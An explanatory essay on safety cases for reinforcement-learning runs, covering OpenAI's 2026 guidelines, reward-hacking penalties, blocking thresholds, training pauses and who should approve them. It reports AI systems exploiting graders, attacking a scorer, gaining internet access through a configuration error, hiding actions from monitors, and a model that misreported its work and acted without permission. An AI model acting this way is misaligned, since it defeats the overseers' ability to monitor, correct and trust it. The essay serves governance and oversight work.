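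Suppose the company whose coding agent earned a point for passing tests wants to train the agent for another month. Its main claim is that this won't teach the agent to fake repairs. It might support this by claiming that a strong attacker can find no exploit in the environments, that staff will notice if the agent finds one anyway, and that they will stop the run before the habit spreads. The evidence would include the results of attacks on each environment, the monitor's detection rate, and the gap between the agent's results on the project tests and on the hidden tests.

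A test report could contain the same evidence as a safety case, but the author of a safety case must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. A reviewer can therefore accept every number and still reject the conclusion. For example, a high detection rate for simple exploits gives little assurance about subtle ones. In the May record, a 31-point gap between the two sets of tests would be enough reason to reject the company's case.

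### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making such a case. The Indian Express reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Many recommendations are about containing and monitoring agents, but several are about the training objective.

Developers should have AI agents clean up training datasets and have people review the data too. They should tune graders to penalise models that exploit an environment. They shouldn't show automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, a rule that OpenAI and Anthropic have both broken by accident. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set "blocking thresholds", presumably results bad enough to stop the work. An outline by thezvi adds that developers should analyse earlier runs when they review environments and graders.

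Xiaomi and the developers of Beam already withhold the reward from attempts they catch cheating. A penalty goes further. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while an exploit always passes the tests and a monitor catches it with probability $q$. If the model loses $c$ points when the monitor catches it, cheating earns on average

$$(1-q) - qc.$$

With $q = 0.6$ and no penalty, cheating earns 0.4 and honest work earns 0.3, so training still favours cheating. With a penalty of one point, cheating earns −0.2. But a cheat that escapes the monitor still earns the full point, so training rewards the model for finding exploits that the monitor misses.

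A blocking threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a developer promises to stop a run if the model cheats in more than 2 per cent of episodes, and staff find five cheats in a random sample of 300. The observed rate is 1.7 per cent, which is below the threshold, but if the true rate were exactly 2 per cent, a sample of that size would still contain five or fewer cheats about 44 per cent of the time. If the developer had to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 2 per cent, staff could find no more than one cheat. The run would therefore continue under a rule based on the observed rate but stop under one that required 95 per cent confidence, so the developer should choose the rule before seeing the results.

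*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that under the guidelines several senior leaders should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. These leaders include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

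Another recommendation is that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including as a data source or grader. Otherwise, a developer could withdraw a model that flattered people but keep using it to score its successor.

### What OpenAI does and what it hopes to do

In September OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A central system called Control Room checks that each job has permission to continue and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal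 use, and another before outside release.

OpenAI therefore has a procedure for stopping a run, but a job can have an approved case without having a good one. The measures on objectives are at different stages:

| Measure | Evidence that OpenAI does it |
|---|---|
| Reviewing datasets and environments | IT之家 reported in September that OpenAI had begun to carry out the guidelines, without saying how much of the data it had reviewed |
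| Penalising exploits | In August OpenAI said it was improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour and reducing the exploitation of graders |
| Keeping reasoning from graders | OpenAI has an automatic detector, which found past breaches |
| Blocking thresholds | OpenAI recommends them, but no public figure says when a reward fault stops a run |

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an early case in which the company paused access to a model because of failures it observed in use. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, began monitoring whole attempts at a task, and then restored limited access.

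OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. METR's investigators concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, this interest in scoring presumably came from earlier training, since a test doesn't normally change a model's weights, and repairing that one scorer wouldn't remove it.

OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited the attack, rapid progress in its research and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for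 the monitored work.

OpenAI extended the hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run to get more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first, but its announcement set no score for them to reach. It later said the hold ended on 28 August. Outsiders therefore know what kind of evidence OpenAI was looking for, but can't judge whether it found enough.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Pausing certain environments is closer to a decision about objectives than pausing a whole model, because the developer has to identify which tasks teach or allow the wrong behaviour. Anthropic could presumably continue training on safer tasks during the pause.

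OpenAI's next pause began after a research model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before training resumed, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found.

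That is evidence that escape would be harder for the agents, but it doesn't show that training had stopped rewarding escape attempts. METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes when they published their findings three weeks after training resumed.

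The decision most clearly about a model's behaviour became public on 28 September, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model was not one of those involved in the September pause.

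OpenAI had said in August that it was training models to be more honest about their actions. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra received that training, so the result doesn't show that the new rewards failed.

Anthropic also delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The company said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

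None of these decisions followed from a compute threshold. Size affected which run OpenAI held back longest, but the company did not specify a number of operations that would have made the run acceptable. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example, because OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future GPT-6 models. A released successor would then have the same pre-training compute as the model OpenAI rejected.

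### When the developer judges its own case

A developer that approves its own safety case has a conflict of interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in April 2025 that, under OpenAI's framework, management makes the final decision after receiving recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk didn't increase. In its November account, OpenAI said decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

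Other companies also rely on internal bodies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), councils within Google DeepMind approve the company's response to a warning, and Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The developer normally writes the safety case because it knows the system best. Operators of British nuclear plants also write their own, but an independent regulator assesses them and can refuse permission. OpenAI has started to let outsiders see some of the evidence. Transluce, one of its embedded assessors, will receive safety-case documents, and a second assessment planned for early 2027 would cover how test results affect release decisions. But thezvi points out that none of the first four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could find the documents convincing without knowing whether a veto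 would stop a training run.

OpenAI shelved a model and paused profitable work, which is the best evidence that the internal process can produce a refusal. Both decisions were costly, but GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old when OpenAI shelved its successor, so the company still had a new flagship to sell. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve the model, so the case is a weak test of what happens when the two conflict.

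People also disagree about what the developer should have to prove. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Sean Heelan says OpenAI assumes by default that reinforcement learning must go ahead while the company tries to minimise incidents. He would allow it only if the company could guarantee that its agents won't interfere with other people's systems. His rule would require the developer to show why a run should start, instead of leaving critics to show why it should stop. Requiring a guarantee against every possible reward fault would probably stop all training, but a developer could reasonably be required to prove that its agents can't reach the internet.

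### Why there is no common stopping point

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies have published safety policies and that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. These thresholds can stop a dangerous model with weak safeguards, but they don't set a limit on reward hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it would hardly have covered the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

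The differences between faults are a good argument against one limit for the whole industry. A model that cheats in 2 per cent of puzzles may be tolerable, but one that falsifies 2 per cent of medical records isn't. A company could still set a limit for each kind of fault and lodge it with a regulator before training begins. The company could change the limit later, but the regulator would see that it had done so after learning the results.

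OpenAI has since proposed a common standard, though its main measure has little to do with rewards. InfoCom reports that the company wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability limit. It would base the limits on perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is a simple function of the loss from pre-training:

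$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, meaning it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Two models with the same base could have similar perplexities but opposite rewards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

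The condition for crossing the first limit is more relevant to objectives, because OpenAI would focus it on whether people can monitor the model. A model that had learned to keep its cheating out of its reasoning might not meet it. OpenAI does not specify who would enforce any of this. It says it paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, which is a fair argument for a shared rule.

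### The charge of "paper safety"

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In established industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases have mostly covered whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and they often rely on the developer having tested the model and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, in addition to testing it without a crash.

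A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. For training objectives, this would mean justifying a reward after the model had learned from it.

OpenAI's guidelines partly answer that criticism because they require a case before reinforcement learning starts. But Feakins and colleagues also object to making separate safety cases for different stages of one system, and OpenAI's reviews could have that weakness. Suppose research reviewers accept a reward for finishing tasks quickly because the agent has no internet access. The reviewers for internal use then rely on that approval and give the agent internet access. Each decision looks reasonable, but nobody has considered what an agent trained for speed will do with the access. A single case covering the reward at every stage would make that omission harder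 to miss.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a different objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may well look hardest for facts in its favour. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. OpenAI's guidelines also include dissents called "pre-mortems", in which people explain beforehand how a project might fail. These would help most if the people writing them could examine the graders themselves and didn't report to the manager who wanted the run.

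thezvi thinks that carrying out the guidelines in full would put the industry far ahead of its present practice, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. That would be particularly useful for finding reward faults, because a blocked attempt still shows what the model has learned to try.

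The method is easier to defend for a reward than for a whole model. A developer can test and repair one environment without proving that the model is safe in every situation. If the case fails, the developer knows which part of training to change.

### From a finding to a decision

The three vetoes in OpenAI's guidelines are enough for most faults that a developer can repair before release. When the developer has a strong interest in a particular answer, someone outside the developer should also have to agree. The proposal in the table follows this principle. In it, "the three leaders" are the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

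| Finding | Response | Who must agree before work continues |
|---|---|---|
| An environment has a known exploit, but no model has trained in it | Repair it, then run fresh attacks and honest attempts | The environment's owner and a reviewer from another team |
| A model exploits a grader during training | Remove the environment and discard the affected episodes; go back to an earlier checkpoint if the habit has spread | Heads of research and safety |
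| The reward rises while an independent measure falls | Stop using the reward and go back to the checkpoint before the fall | Heads of research and safety |
| A grader has seen the model's reasoning | Block its access, count the affected episodes and test for lost monitorability | Head of safety, after reporting the count and the size of the run to the regulator |
| Cheating has spread to behaviour that no grader scored | Pause the run and test the repair on a smaller model | The three leaders and an outside assessor who can read the graders |
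| A model tries to get round its restrictions, even unsuccessfully | Pause the run, strengthen containment and look for rewards that favour the attempt | The three leaders and an outside assessor who can verify the fixes |
| A misaligned model has graded or taught other models | Trace and retest every model it influenced | The three leaders |
| A finished model deceives users more than its predecessor did | Withhold it and retrain from a checkpoint before the change | The three leaders, the board's safety committee and an outside assessor |
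| An audit finds nothing, but a grader is known to be faulty | Repair the grader before the next round of training | Heads of research and safety |
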